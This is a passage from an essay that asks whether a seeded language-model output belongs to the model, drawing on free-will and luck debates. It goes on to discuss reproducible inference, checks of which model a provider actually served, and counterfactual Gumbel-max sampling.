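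Fixing the seed also ties the particular answer more closely to what the model has learned. Suppose better training had raised the probability of "No" from 0.97 to 0.99. If the draw is truly random, the person would have been less likely to get the harmful answer, but there is arguably no fact about which number would have come up. With seed 2, the number would still have been 0.98, which is now below the dividing line, so she would have got the warning. About twenty of the thirty seeds would switch from "Yes" to "No" in this way. With any of those seeds, she got the harmful answer partly because the model gave "Yes" a probability of 3% rather than 1%.

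Libertarians can't use this argument, although the luck objection was aimed at them, because fixing the seed leaves only one possible answer. Compatibilists can say that a determined answer may still be a system's own, but they don't think being determined is enough to make it so. An epileptic seizure may be determined too, yet it isn't the person's own act. Compatibilists look at whether the causes include the agent's values or judgment.

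### The case for no

The seed explains where the 0.98 came from, but that explanation is no more about medicines than the draw was. Imagine a pharmacist who tells a customer that the combination is safe whenever the number on the receipt ends in 98, 99 or 00. Her conduct is perfectly regular, and anyone who knows the rule can predict it. Nobody would say that her "Yes" expresses her view of the medicines better than if she had drawn lots. (She did at least adopt the rule, whereas the model never adopted its seed.)

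Which answer a seed gives also depends on the order in which the software lists the tokens. If it had listed "Yes" first, about thirty seeds would still give "Yes", but none of them would be among the original thirty. Seed 2 would then give the warning, so even the link between better training and this person's answer depends on that order.

Fixing a single seed for everyone doesn't reduce the risk either. If a thousand people send exactly the same question, they all get the same answer. About thirty of the thousand seeds give everyone the harmful answer and the rest give it to no one, so the expected number of harmful answers is still about thirty.

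The seed also has to come from somewhere, and if the software takes it from physical noise, chance has only moved from the answer to the selection of the seed. Dennett and Mele both thought chance did less harm when it came early, but in their accounts it supplied thoughts that the person could then weigh, and the model can't weigh its seed.

### Does it matter whether the chance is real?

Alan Turing noticed in 1950 that pseudo-random numbers can stand in for chance. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", he describes a computer with a random element, whose instructions may include throwing a die. People sometimes say that such a machine has free will, though he wouldn't use the phrase himself. He adds that an observer can't normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a similar effect can come from basing its choices on the digits of pi, which look random but are fixed.

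Calude, Kroon and Poznanovic (2016), in *Free will is compatible with randomness*, distinguish two senses of "random" that Turing's remark combines. People may call something random because a chance process produced it, or because it has no pattern that we can discern or explain. Software and coin tosses can both produce results that are random in the second sense without any indeterminism. A coin's fall is in principle as predictable as the motion of the planets, but nobody knows the starting conditions precisely enough to predict it. Calude and his colleagues argue that "true" randomness, meaning a sequence with no correlations at all, is mathematically impossible, and that sequences can only be random to varying degrees.

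That result doesn't affect Shabo's argument, which concerns whether the past left the outcome open, not whether a sequence has a pattern. Calude and colleagues make a more relevant point, that real chance doesn't obviously challenge free will very differently from determinism, since in both cases the choice seems to result from events beyond the agent's control. Radioactive decay and a seed taken from a clock are equally beyond the model's control.

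"Who's Afraid of Determinism?" (2002), by Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett, uses two chess programs to explain what it means to say that a machine could have done something else. The programs play each other repeatedly on a deterministic computer. They consult a pseudo-random number generator, so the games differ, but restarting the series from the same state produces the same games. If one program loses a game in which it didn't castle, we can ask whether it could have castled. With everything held the same, including the state of the generator, it couldn't. But somebody who wants to understand the program will ask what it does when circumstances are slightly different, and may find that it often castles. Replacing the generator with a source of real chance wouldn't make the program any more capable of castling.

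In this broad sense, the model could have said "No" under seed 2, because it would have said "No" under about 970 neighbouring seeds. Fixing the seed doesn't change this general ability. But the ability doesn't show that the model controlled the "Yes", just as a golfer's general ability to sink short putts doesn't show that she controlled a putt that hit a pebble.

According to Information Philosopher's *Free Will Questions* (2018), Dennett has long said that pseudo-random numbers are good enough for the stage of a decision at which considerations come to mind. The page asks whether he is happy with the resulting determinism and suggests that quantum noise in the brain would be a more natural source of alternatives. People who think freedom needs an open future have a reason to want quantum noise, but the choice of source makes no difference to those who object to sampling because the random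 number has nothing to do with medicines.

### Two readings of the same model

Whether the seed belongs in a description of the model is itself open to dispute. Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, a 2026 paper, contrasts a literal reading of a language model with an idealised one. He is interested in what a model would have said if the prompt had been different, but his distinction also helps with ownership. On the idealised reading, each token *T* is a random variable, and the tokens before it fix only its probabilities:

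$$T_i \sim P(T_i \mid T_1, \dots, T_{i-1})$$

The literal reading takes into account that models run on deterministic machines. A token is then a function of the earlier tokens and a number *U*, and the generator computes *U* from some detail β, such as the time of execution:

$$T_i = g(U_i, T_1, \dots, T_{i-1}), \qquad U_i = s(\beta)$$

Many choices of *g* and *U*, such as listing "No" first or listing "Yes" first, produce the same probabilities. So the probabilities alone don't determine which seeds lead to which answers.

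Beckers prefers the idealised reading because it fits how people intend a language model to work. If the software takes its seed from the time it runs, then on the literal reading, what the model would most likely have said depends on whether we suppose it is Tuesday or Wednesday. He thinks such details are irrelevant and notes that computer scientists normally set them aside when they define what a probabilistic program means.

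If he is right, the case for yes starts to look odd. It has to count seed 2 as part of the system, because "Yes" isn't certain without the seed. But then the model that answered on Tuesday and the model that answered on Wednesday are two different systems. One always gives the harmful answer to this question and the other never does, so neither has a 3% chance of giving it. To say something general about the model, such as that it is fairly safe on drug questions, we have to leave the seed out again.

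### Open at one level, closed at another

List combines the two readings by distinguishing an AI system's micro-state from its macro-state. The micro-state includes every binary operation in the hardware, whereas the macro-state includes only such things as the system's beliefs, goals and options. Many micro-states can underlie the same macro-state, so the macro-state may leave many more possibilities open than the micro-state does. A system can therefore be deterministic at the micro-level and still have alternatives at the level where we describe it as an agent.

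In the medicine example, the thousand seeds are a thousand micro-states of one macro-state, in which the model has processed the question and is much more likely to answer "No" than "Yes". Both answers are possible given the macro-state alone, but only "Yes" is possible given seed 2 as well. If List is right that alternatives at the macro-level are the ones that matter, fixing the seed doesn't change which alternatives the model has.

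Fixing the seed doesn't make List's third condition for free will, causal control, easier to meet. We saw that the model's state of representing the medicines as dangerous fails both halves of the difference-making test as the cause of "Yes". If we count only reruns with seed 2 as similar circumstances, the model in that state outputs "Yes" every time, so the state passes one half. But if the model had been in the contrary state and had favoured "Yes", seed 2 would also have given "Yes". The answer doesn't depend on the state, so the state still fails the other half. Counting only reruns with the same seed also seems against the spirit of the test, since List thinks highly specific brain states are too fine-grained to explain human actions.

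Kokko (2023), in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, objects that openness at the macro-level brings back the problem of luck. He understands control as reasons-responsiveness, the ability to act on the reasons one has. If someone correctly sees that she has good reasons to choose A and not B, but those reasons don't determine her choice, she may choose B and so act less in accordance with her reasons. Chance does no practical harm if the probability of B is one in a million, but any effect it has is bad. Kokko therefore thinks that List may have combined the worst of both positions, because only one choice can actually occur, and that choice may still be random relative to the person's reasons.

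The seeded "Yes" fits that description. At the lowest level of the computation, no other answer was possible, but what the model has learned about the medicines counted, on balance, against "Yes".

List and Wlodek Rabinowicz had already tried to answer the worry about randomness. They say that an act is free only if the agent also endorses it, and that she can have several options open while endorsing only one. On their account, Martin Luther could have renounced his views at Worms, but he couldn't have endorsed doing so. Kokko asks whether someone in Luther's position might still end up doing what he doesn't endorse. If he might, he is merely lucky when his act matches his values. If he can't, his values determine what he does, and he no longer has the open options that List wanted him to have.

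Kokko accepts that last result and amends the theory. The options should be open, meaning that only the agent's own process of choosing rules any of them out. That process should be deterministic and respond to reasons. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Paradox of Freedom* (2025), he adds that the trouble arises whenever someone with all the same motives could act otherwise for no reason, whatever the underlying physics.

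Determinism gives an agent control when her reasons determine what she does. Fixing the seed makes the selection deterministic, but the selection still depends on a number that has nothing to do with reasons. The procedure seems to meet the amended theory, since both "No" and "Yes" are open before it picks one, but it doesn't provide the kind of determinism that a compatibilist like Kokko needs.

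### Luck without chance

Someone might still insist that a determined answer can't be a matter of luck. Levy's book *Hard Luck* rejects that idea, and it is meant to trouble compatibilists as much as libertarians. Hill, in *What's Luck Got to Do with the Luck Pincer?*, quotes his summary: "It is not ontology that rules out free will, it is luck". The argument, which Levy calls the luck pincer, has two premises:

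1. Every morally significant act involves present luck, constitutive luck or both.
2. Present luck and constitutive luck each remove moral responsibility.

Constitutive luck is luck in what kind of person one is, including one's abilities and temperament. Present luck is luck at or around the time of a choice, such as happening to pass an advertisement on the way to work, and it need not come from indeterminism.

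Levy's definition of the kind of luck that depends on chance, as Hill reports it, has three conditions. The event must matter to the agent, be outside the agent's direct control, and fail to happen in a large enough share of nearby possible worlds, meaning situations that differ only slightly from the actual one. The more the event matters, the smaller that share can be. In one of Hill's examples, Walter wins a lottery by guessing all six balls. To judge whether he was lucky, we hold some facts fixed across the nearby worlds, such as that he bought a ticket and that the lottery was fair, but not the exact path of each ball. Walter was extremely lucky because he would have lost if the balls had fallen slightly differently, and this would be true even if the laws of nature determined the path of every ball.

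A seed is like the path of the balls. If we hold the weights, the prompt and the settings fixed and let the seed vary, "Yes" fails to come up in 97% of nearby worlds, so the run with seed 2 was lucky in Levy's sense although nothing about it was undetermined. Holding the seed fixed as well would be like holding every ball to its path, and then no lottery win would count as luck. (The condition that the event must matter to the agent is harder to apply, since it is doubtful that anything matters to a model. The answer certainly matters to the person who asked.)

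Levy's account of direct control supports the same conclusion. Levy says a person has direct control over an event when she can bring it about through some basic action that she knows will bring it about. The action needn't be certain to work, but its probability of working should be high. Fixing seed 2 raises the probability of "Yes" to 100% but gives the model no knowledge that "Yes" will follow.

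The other half of Levy's pincer argument applies to acts that involve no present luck. Jane comes from a family of thieves, approves of how they raised her, and steals an unprotected wallet. Levy agrees that she has direct control over the theft, but he thinks her upbringing, which was bad luck, settled what she would do. A model that gave the warning under every seed would be in Jane's position, because its training settled the answer and it had no control over its training.

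Hill rejects both premises. His counterexample to the first is Smith, who comes across an injured man while nobody else is about and calls an ambulance. Smith's decision wasn't present luck, because he would have called in nearly all nearby worlds. The ordinary empathy and moral sense behind it weren't constitutive luck either, because nearly everybody develops them, and Levy himself counts a trait as constitutive luck only if it varies significantly among people. Hill's counterexample to the second premise is Ginny, who gives a large sum to charity, although in 30% of nearby worlds she decides not to, perhaps because she misses an advertisement in some of them. He thinks she may deserve less praise than someone who would have given in 95% of nearby worlds, but sees no reason to think she deserves none. Similarly, a baseball player who hits a home run might easily have missed the ball, yet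 his skill is a large part of why he hit it.

In response to Levy's demand for a contrastive explanation, Hill cites Garrett's case of a man who gives a dollar to one person in a crowded street and has no idea why he chose that one. The man is still responsible for giving it. Luck can also contribute to an event without fully explaining it, so we can accept that Ginny and the baseball player were lucky and still give them some credit.

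These replies help the model's "No" more than its "Yes". The warning comes up in nearly all nearby worlds, as Smith's call does, and what the model has learned about the medicines explains it. Ginny gave because she wanted people to have clean water, and she endorses that reason, but nothing comparable explains a "Yes" that comes up in 3% of nearby worlds. Hill is right that luck doesn't have to remove all responsibility, but his reasons apply equally to answers drawn by real chance. Fixing the seed therefore makes no difference whether Levy or Hill is right. If Levy is right, the seeded "Yes" is a matter of luck, and if Hill is right, there was already little reason to doubt that an ordinary sampled "No" is the model's own.

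### Temperature zero

Developers who want the same answer every time often set the temperature to zero instead, which removes the draw. Beckers describes the model in this state as a simple function from prompt to output, at least approximately. It is as deterministic as a model with a fixed seed, but something else does the determining:

| Setting | What settles "Yes" or "No" | Of 1,000 people who send the question, how many get "Yes" |
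|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, real chance | The draw | About 30 |
| Temperature 1, a new seed each time | The seed | About 30 |
| Temperature 1, one seed for everyone | The seed | None, or all 1,000 |
| Temperature 0 | Which answer the model makes likelier | None |

In the last row, the model's state is the difference-making cause of the warning in List's sense, because a model that represents the medicines as dangerous always says "No" and one that represents them as safe would always say "Yes". Greedy decoding also comes close to meeting Kokko's requirement, since several options are available and a fixed rule picks the one the model favours most. If determinism can make an answer more the model's own, it does so here.

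Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but it also changes the distribution. If different settings amount to different language models, as Beckers also holds, an operator who changes the temperature replaces one system with another. The warning at temperature zero may well be fully the second system's own, but this doesn't make the "Yes" at temperature 1 any more or less the first system's own.

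The most likely token can also misrepresent what the model is mostly disposed to say. Suppose a model can open a warning with "No", "Don't" or "Avoid", each with a probability of 0.2, and a harmful answer only with "Yes", which has a probability of 0.4. Sampling at temperature 1 gives the warning to about 600 people in a thousand. Greedy decoding removes the randomness by always picking the most likely token, "Yes", so everyone gets the harmful answer even though the warning better reflects the model's dispositions.

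Even when the most likely token belongs to the most likely answer, always choosing it hides how close the decision was. At temperature zero, a model that gives "No" a probability of 0.51 answers this question the same way as one that gives it 0.97. The second has something like a settled judgment, while the first could have gone the other way if the question had been worded slightly differently. That difference matters if the output is to express the model's judgment, but the output no longer shows it. Kokko makes a related point about people with his example of Alice, a kleptomaniac who always tries to steal when she is in a shop. Her behaviour is perfectly regular, but this is a defect because what she does doesn't change when her reasons do.

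### A seed that somebody picked

Suppose the engineer has kept her list of the thirty seeds and wants to embarrass the company that made the model. She runs the question with seed 2 in front of a journalist. The model answers that the combination is safe, and it will give the same answer whenever the journalist checks. The computation is the same as in any other run with seed 2, yet most of us would say this answer is largely hers.

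Mele's zygote argument, from the 2006 book that tells Bob's story, is about a similar situation. In a deterministic universe, a goddess called Diana creates a zygote in a woman called Mary. Diana knows the laws of nature and the state of the universe, and she arranges the atoms exactly as she does because she wants a certain event to happen thirty years later. The zygote grows into Ernie, a thoughtful man with excellent self-control. Thirty years later he deliberates, judges that a certain act is best and does it, and so brings about the event that Diana wanted. The argument then runs:

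1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie doesn't act freely and isn't morally responsible for what he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility go, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any normal zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

Mele doesn't endorse the conclusion, and compatibilists resist it. Some accept that Ernie is responsible despite his strange origins, because his act came from his own deliberation and values. Others look for a difference between a goddess with a plan and the blind causes that produce everyone else.

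The argument carries over to seeds. If the engineer's "Yes" isn't the model's own because she picked the seed, and picking makes no difference to how the model produced the word, then the same "Yes" isn't the model's own when the seed comes from a clock. Anyone who says that fixing the seed makes an output fully the model's own must say the same of the output the engineer searched for. A hard-headed compatibilist might accept this, as some do about Ernie, but it is harder to accept about the model. Ernie's act agrees with his own judgment of what was best, whereas the engineer's "Yes" goes against the model's strong leaning, and she found it by passing over the 970 seeds that didn't give it.

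Diana also did far more to Ernie than the engineer did to the model. Diana settled Ernie's whole character, so the developer who trained the model is a better counterpart for her. The engineer did not change the weights but selected which of the model's dispositions would show. How much her selection contributes depends on how rare the answer is. To get a "Yes" that has a 3% probability, she has to try about 33 seeds on average, and to get a harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000, she has to try about 100,000. To get the warning, she can nearly always use the first seed she tries, and her choice adds almost nothing to what the model would have said anyway.

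Calude and colleagues' discussion of people who use random generators helps explain why the picked "Yes" looks like the engineer's. They argue that someone who consults a generator but keeps the final say hasn't lost any freedom, because she is only taking advice. If she lets the generator decide, she gives up the decision just as she would by letting another person decide. They add that it makes no difference if she never agreed to give it up. A model with an ordinary sampler doesn't have the final say over its token, whether the seed came from a clock or from the engineer. An engineer who picks the seed therefore takes nothing from the model that it had with a clock, though we can now blame her as well.

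She has also gained control, in Levy's sense, that nobody had before. She can type a 2, which is a basic action, and she knows that "Yes" will follow. If the sampling were truly random, she would get "Yes" only three times in a hundred. Fixing the seed therefore adds control, but only for someone who knows what the seed does.

A model could share in that control only under unusual conditions, because an ordinary sampler never passes the random number to the model. The model would have to receive the number 0.98 before it computed its probabilities, and it would have to be able to shift them in response. A model that aimed to give the warning could then guarantee it by raising the probability of "No" above 0.98, so the answer would depend on its aim.

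## What do fixed seeds restore in practice?

Recording the seed doesn't turn a "Yes" picked by chance into the model's judgment, but it can help engineers replay a run, check which system produced a text, or find out whether a change in the question caused a change in the answer. These tasks are easiest if the same inputs always produce the same words, as the example of the thousand seeds assumed.

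### Whether reruns repeat

The clearest test is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. Its researchers gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. With no random draw, every answer should have been the same, but they got 80 different answers, and the most common one came up only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, which 992 runs gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

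The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the differences arise because graphics chips do thousands of calculations at once and may add the results in whatever order they finish. It says the calculations that produce a token's probabilities almost never add numbers this way. When its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one chip, the results matched to the last bit.

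Even with a fixed seed, batch size can change a model's output. A server handles many users' requests together in batches, and the software divides up its sums differently for a large batch than for a small one. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different token scores on a busy server than on a quiet one, which can change the top-scoring token when two are almost tied. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server always gives the same answers, but users don't know what other people are sending.

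Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the software so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed the model. In a test with a smaller model on one chip, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first corrected version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, later adopted the same approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of about 34% on SGLang's two faster set-ups, compared with about 62% for the Thinking Machines Lab version. SGLang also lets the user give each request its own seed, so runs above temperature zero repeat too. LMSYS still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and the first release did not support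 models that route each token through only some of their weights.

Even a corrected server may not match a different program running the same weights. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on five serving programs and a reference program, with the temperature set to zero and requests sent one at a time to remove the effect of batch size. One small reasoning model got 78.5% of school mathematics problems right in the reference program and 61.9% in Ollama, a program often used to run models on personal computers. Its answers differed between the two programs on 27% of the problems. The same model's vulnerability to prompts designed to get around its safety training also varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs. Some of these gaps came from default settings that developers could correct, and the rest from small numerical differences. Anyone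 who wants to replay an answer therefore needs to record the serving program and its version along with the seed.

Users can set a seed for each request in open programs such as SGLang and vLLM. OpenAI also offers developers a seed but promises only "mostly deterministic" outputs. It advises them to check the system fingerprint, a code that identifies the current combination of weights and infrastructure. Microsoft shows a seed in use in its documentation for OpenAI's models on Azure. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, users say that the seed works only through the Chat Completions interface. OpenAI (2026) still listed that interface for a new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in late September 2026, but the listing doesn't show that the model accepts a seed.

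### Other people's traffic

At temperature zero, rounding can't change the answer to the medicine question, because "No" is far ahead. But suppose a model gives both answers probabilities so close to 0.5 that the last few digits decide which is ahead. Two people could ask the same question a minute apart, with the same settings, and get opposite answers because more people were using the service the first time.

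For the purposes of ownership, this is the same kind of luck as the luck of the seed, because the number of other users has no more to do with medicines than the seed does. Unlike the luck of the seed, though, it isn't controlled by the usual remedies. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw and recording the seed makes it repeatable, but neither controls how many other people are using the system.

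At temperature zero, rounding differences caused by server traffic can change the model's choice only when it is nearly undecided. A model that is evenly split between "Yes" and "No" on a question of drug safety has a serious fault whichever answer it gives. If it is split between two true answers, such as "Queens, New York" and "New York City", the traffic affects only the wording. In a long answer, however, a harmless early difference can lead to larger ones. Rounding can also matter above temperature zero. If it moves the dividing line between "No" and "Yes" from 0.97 to 0.9699, about one seed in 10,000 gives the opposite answer.

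Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues (2025), in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, suggest that unrepeatable behaviour might be a basis for genuinely new behaviour and for AI with agency of its own. They attribute it to rounding combined with the arbitrary order in which parallel hardware works, which is close to the explanation that Thinking Machines Lab rejects. If batch size is the cause, engineers could repeat the runs by sending the same requests in the same batches. It would also be strange if Qwen3-235B had something like agency on an ordinary server and lost it when engineers fixed the order of its additions.

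### Checking which model answered

Many companies sell access to open models that other companies trained, and some do not run the model they advertise. In an earlier audit cited in *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a third of the Llama services tested deviated from the original weights. A provider can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. Accidental faults can also change a model's output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the model's most likely tokens from being chosen. Among other things, the model wrote Thai or Chinese characters in reply to English prompts. A similar fault that blocked "No" in the medicine example would give all thousand people the harmful answer, even though the weights would be unchanged.

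Karvonen and colleagues catch such problems by having the provider generate an answer with a seed that the checker also knows. The checker runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model, which gives the scores at every position in a single pass. The checker then recreates the random numbers from the seed and works out which token the copy would have chosen at each position. When the provider is honest, over 98% of the tokens match. At 98%, and if mismatches are independent, a plain rerun would reproduce a 200-token answer word for word only about 2% of the time. The token-by-token check still works because it always follows the provider's text, so one mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons.

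When a token doesn't match, the checker measures how far its score is below that of the copy's choice. Rounding usually produces small gaps, while a different model produces more large ones, so averaging over many tokens distinguishes the two causes. In tests, the method identified models with weights quantized to 4 bits almost perfectly from 300 tokens. It was less reliable when the same model ran on different types of chip and the temperature was 1.1 instead of the promised 1.0.

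Without the seed, the checker can only judge whether a text looks like something the model would write. Karvonen and colleagues showed how a cheat could exploit this by adjusting the temperature of a cheaper model until its words were, on average, as surprising as the real model's. A check based on average surprise then did little better than chance, but the seeded check still worked.

A seeded check can also tell a sampled word from an inserted one, which an ordinary model can't do. Suppose a company claims that the model answered "Yes" to the medicine question under seed 1. The trusted copy gets 0.42 from that seed and answers "No". Since 0.42 is far from the dividing line at 0.97, rounding can't explain the difference, and the "Yes" must have come from somewhere else. Checks that compare only the model's internal activity would miss this, because a provider could write any text, run it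 through the model and honestly report the activity. Karvonen and colleagues call such a check "a proof of reconstructability rather than generation authenticity".

The check's reliability depends on how the seed is chosen. A company that picks its own seed can try different ones until one yields "Yes", though finding a seed that yields a particular long text would take far too many tries. Letting the user set the seed is safer, and Karvonen and colleagues ask providers to allow this.

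Passing the check shows that a text is a model's own only in the weakest sense, that this system and no other produced it. A one-word answer is poor evidence even of that, because any model that gives "No" a probability of less than 0.98 would also say "Yes" under seed 2. The method also needs a copy of the weights, so outsiders can't use it to check closed models. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), customers and outside auditors typically see only a fixed interface and can't control sampling. Checks at temperature zero need no seed, but a dishonest provider could pass them by running the real model only for those requests.

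Other methods from 2026 don't use the seed. *One Token Is Enough* identifies models by the bias in their attempts at random choice, such as their favourite numbers. Gu and colleagues found the same biases when they asked models to run a lottery. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents an audit that flagged a different base model 78% of the time and the same model at a slightly different temperature only 8% of the time. The audit therefore usually treats a model as the same system after a small temperature change, although it flagged a switch to temperature zero 60% of the time.

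*IMMACULATE* (2026) uses cryptographic proofs to check that a provider did the promised computation, and checks only a random sample of requests to save effort. If a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests and checking a bad request exposes the cheating only 1% of the time, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching the provider.

### Keeping the noise and changing the question

Someone who got "Yes" may wonder whether she would have got the warning if she had worded her question differently. Asking again with the new wording doesn't answer this, because the random draw also changes and might explain any difference. The natural solution is to change the wording while keeping the same draw.

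Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* that reusing the original seed isn't always enough. In their example, a model says its favourite colour is blue and that blue is the colour of the sea. To find out how it would have continued after "purple", one replaces the first "blue" and lets the model carry on from there. But if the generator restarts from the same seed, the first new token gets the random number that a token near the beginning got in the original run. Chatzi and colleagues therefore save the generator's state at every token and use the same numbers at the same positions.

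They also choose a particular sampler, based on what is known as the Gumbel-max trick. Instead of a single number for the whole list, every token *i* gets its own random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, which the sampler turns into noise $g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$. It then adds the noise to the logarithm of the token's probability and takes the token with the highest total:

$$\text{chosen token} = \arg\max_i \,(\ln p_i + g_i)$$

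Over many runs, each token's share of wins matches its probability. In the medicine example, the logarithms of the probabilities are about −0.03 for "No" and −3.51 for "Yes". Suppose the noise added to them is −0.5 for "No" and 3.4 for "Yes". The totals are −0.53 and −0.11, so "Yes" wins. If better training had raised the probability of "No" to 0.99, the same noise would have produced totals of −0.51 and −1.21. "No" would have won, and the model would have given the warning.

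This sampler has a property called counterfactual stability. The same noise produces the same answer after a change in the prompt if the change raises that answer's probability by at least as large a factor as any other's. So a model that said "Yes" when that answer had a 3% probability would still say "Yes" if the change raised it to 5%.

Karvonen and colleagues note that vLLM and most other modern serving programs already use the Gumbel-max trick because it is faster on graphics chips. The popular Hugging Face library instead works down the list of possible tokens with a single random number, as in the original medicine example. The same weights, question and seed can therefore produce "No" in one program and "Yes" in another, even if both compute exactly the same probabilities.

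Chatzi and colleagues used their method on a story that Llama 3 8B, a small open model, wrote about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island but loses everything. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model generate the rest again. With new noise, the story soon diverged from the original. With the original noise, it stayed the same for a while, but this time the captain wished for her lost love and got him back. Since the noise was the same, the ending must have changed because the new name changed the model's probabilities.

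The same method can reveal bias that averages hide. When the model made up census records, the median income was the same for men and women. When the researchers changed each fictional person's sex and kept the noise the same, income stayed the same or fell for most men changed to women, and stayed the same or rose for most women changed to men.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, kept the prompt and changed the model. They used a fact-editing technique to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome in GPT-2 XL, an early open model. Since they hadn't stored the original noise, they worked backwards from each text to noise that could have produced it, then used that noise to generate what the edited model would have written. Of the 75 texts that had placed the museum in Paris, 54.6% now placed it in Rome and the rest still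 placed it in Paris. Unrelated details also changed. In one text, a founding by Bernard le Gendre in 1308 became one by Pope Hadrian in 1108. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to adjust how closely a new text resembles a reference text, and applies this to student writing.

### Two samplers that disagree

These methods answer the question about the different wording, but the answer depends on the sampler. Beckers shows this with a small example in which both the input and the output have only two possible values. To put it in terms of the medicine question, suppose a model says "Yes" 3% of the time to one wording of the question and 5% of the time to another. Two samplers each use a single number between 0 and 1:

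| Sampler | Numbers that give "Yes" to the first wording | Numbers that give "Yes" to the second wording | With a draw of 0.98, the second wording gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists "No" first for both wordings | 0.97 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 | "Yes" |
| Lists "No" first for the first wording and "Yes" first for the second | 0.97 to 1 | 0 to 0.05 | "No" |

Both samplers give "Yes" to 3% of people who use the first wording and 5% of those who use the second, so no one could tell them apart from fresh runs, however many they made. But suppose a user got "Yes" with the first wording and wants to know what the second wording would have given her with the same draw. The first sampler would certainly have given "Yes" again, and the second would certainly have given the warning.

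Both Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues specify a sampler because the probabilities alone don't settle such questions. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel-max version partly on the grounds that it belongs to a family of models of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced in 1927. Chatzi and colleagues find counterfactual stability appealing but accept that whether it is appropriate depends on the application. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that, as a side effect, the method always raises the probability of the token the model actually produced.

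Beckers objects that the Gumbel-max sampler adds more than stability. In one of his examples, a model has given the second of three possible answers. A change of prompt would rule that answer out and leave probabilities of 0.4 for the first and 0.6 for the third. The Gumbel-max method gives 0.35 and 0.65 instead, though nothing about the original answer favours the third over the first. He also thinks both teams are inconsistent about where the model ends, because they include the noise in their description of the model but assume they can replace the sampler without changing the model.

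His own proposal is to make a fresh random draw for the new question. The person who got "Yes" to the first wording would then have had a 5% chance of getting "Yes" to the second, and we can't learn anything more about that from her actual answer. This is much simpler, and it works for closed models too, since it requires only running the new prompt. But it gives up on holding luck fixed.

### Dividing an answer between the model and the noise

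Someone might still hope to use these methods to divide responsibility for the "Yes", attributing to the model the part that changes when we fix the noise and vary the model. For example, the better-trained model mentioned earlier gives "Yes" to ten people in a thousand instead of thirty.

If the sampler always lists "No" first, the better model would have spared twenty of the thirty people who were harmed, so one could say that poor training made the difference for two-thirds of them. If the sampler instead lists "Yes" first for the better model, all thirty would have got the warning, but ten people who were safe would have got "Yes". Poor training then makes the difference for all thirty. Each answer has the same probability under both samplers, and in both cases better training would have spared twenty people on balance.

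Someone who knows the actual sampler and the seeds can say which of these is true of the people who used it. That could matter a great deal to a patient who wants to know whether she would have been safe with a better model. But it would be odd if reordering the sampler's list could change how much a "Yes" was the model's own.

The drop from thirty harmful answers to ten doesn't depend on the sampler, so we can attribute it to training with more confidence than we can any single answer. The drop reflects the model's probabilities, and we can find it without recording a seed.
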